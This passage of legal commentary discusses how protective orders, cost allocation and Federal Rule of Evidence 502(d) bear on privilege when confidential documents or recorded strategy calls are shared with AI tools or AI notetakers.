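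Many existing protective orders don't mention AI but limit who may receive confidential documents. Favro, in *Protecting Privilege and Work Product in Discovery After Heppner and Warner*, therefore advises against giving such documents to tools like Claude whose privacy policies let the company share what users type. That advice is safe for a firm that can buy a better tool. For people who can't afford one, a judge could require a company that wants strict limits on AI to pay for a tool that meets them, because the federal rules allow a protective order to allocate expenses.

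Early in a case, judges can also issue an order under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d), which can prevent a side that hands over a privileged transcript by mistake from waiving privilege, in that case and in others. An agreement between the two sides binds only them. The rule covers disclosures "connected with the litigation", which might include disclosure to a notetaker that records a strategy call after the foreman sues. It probably wouldn't cover the roofer's first call, months before any lawsuit.

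To protect that call, Rule 502 would have to cover accidental disclosures outside court proceedings. Judges can't make that change alone, because a federal rule that modifies a privilege takes effect only if Congress approves it.
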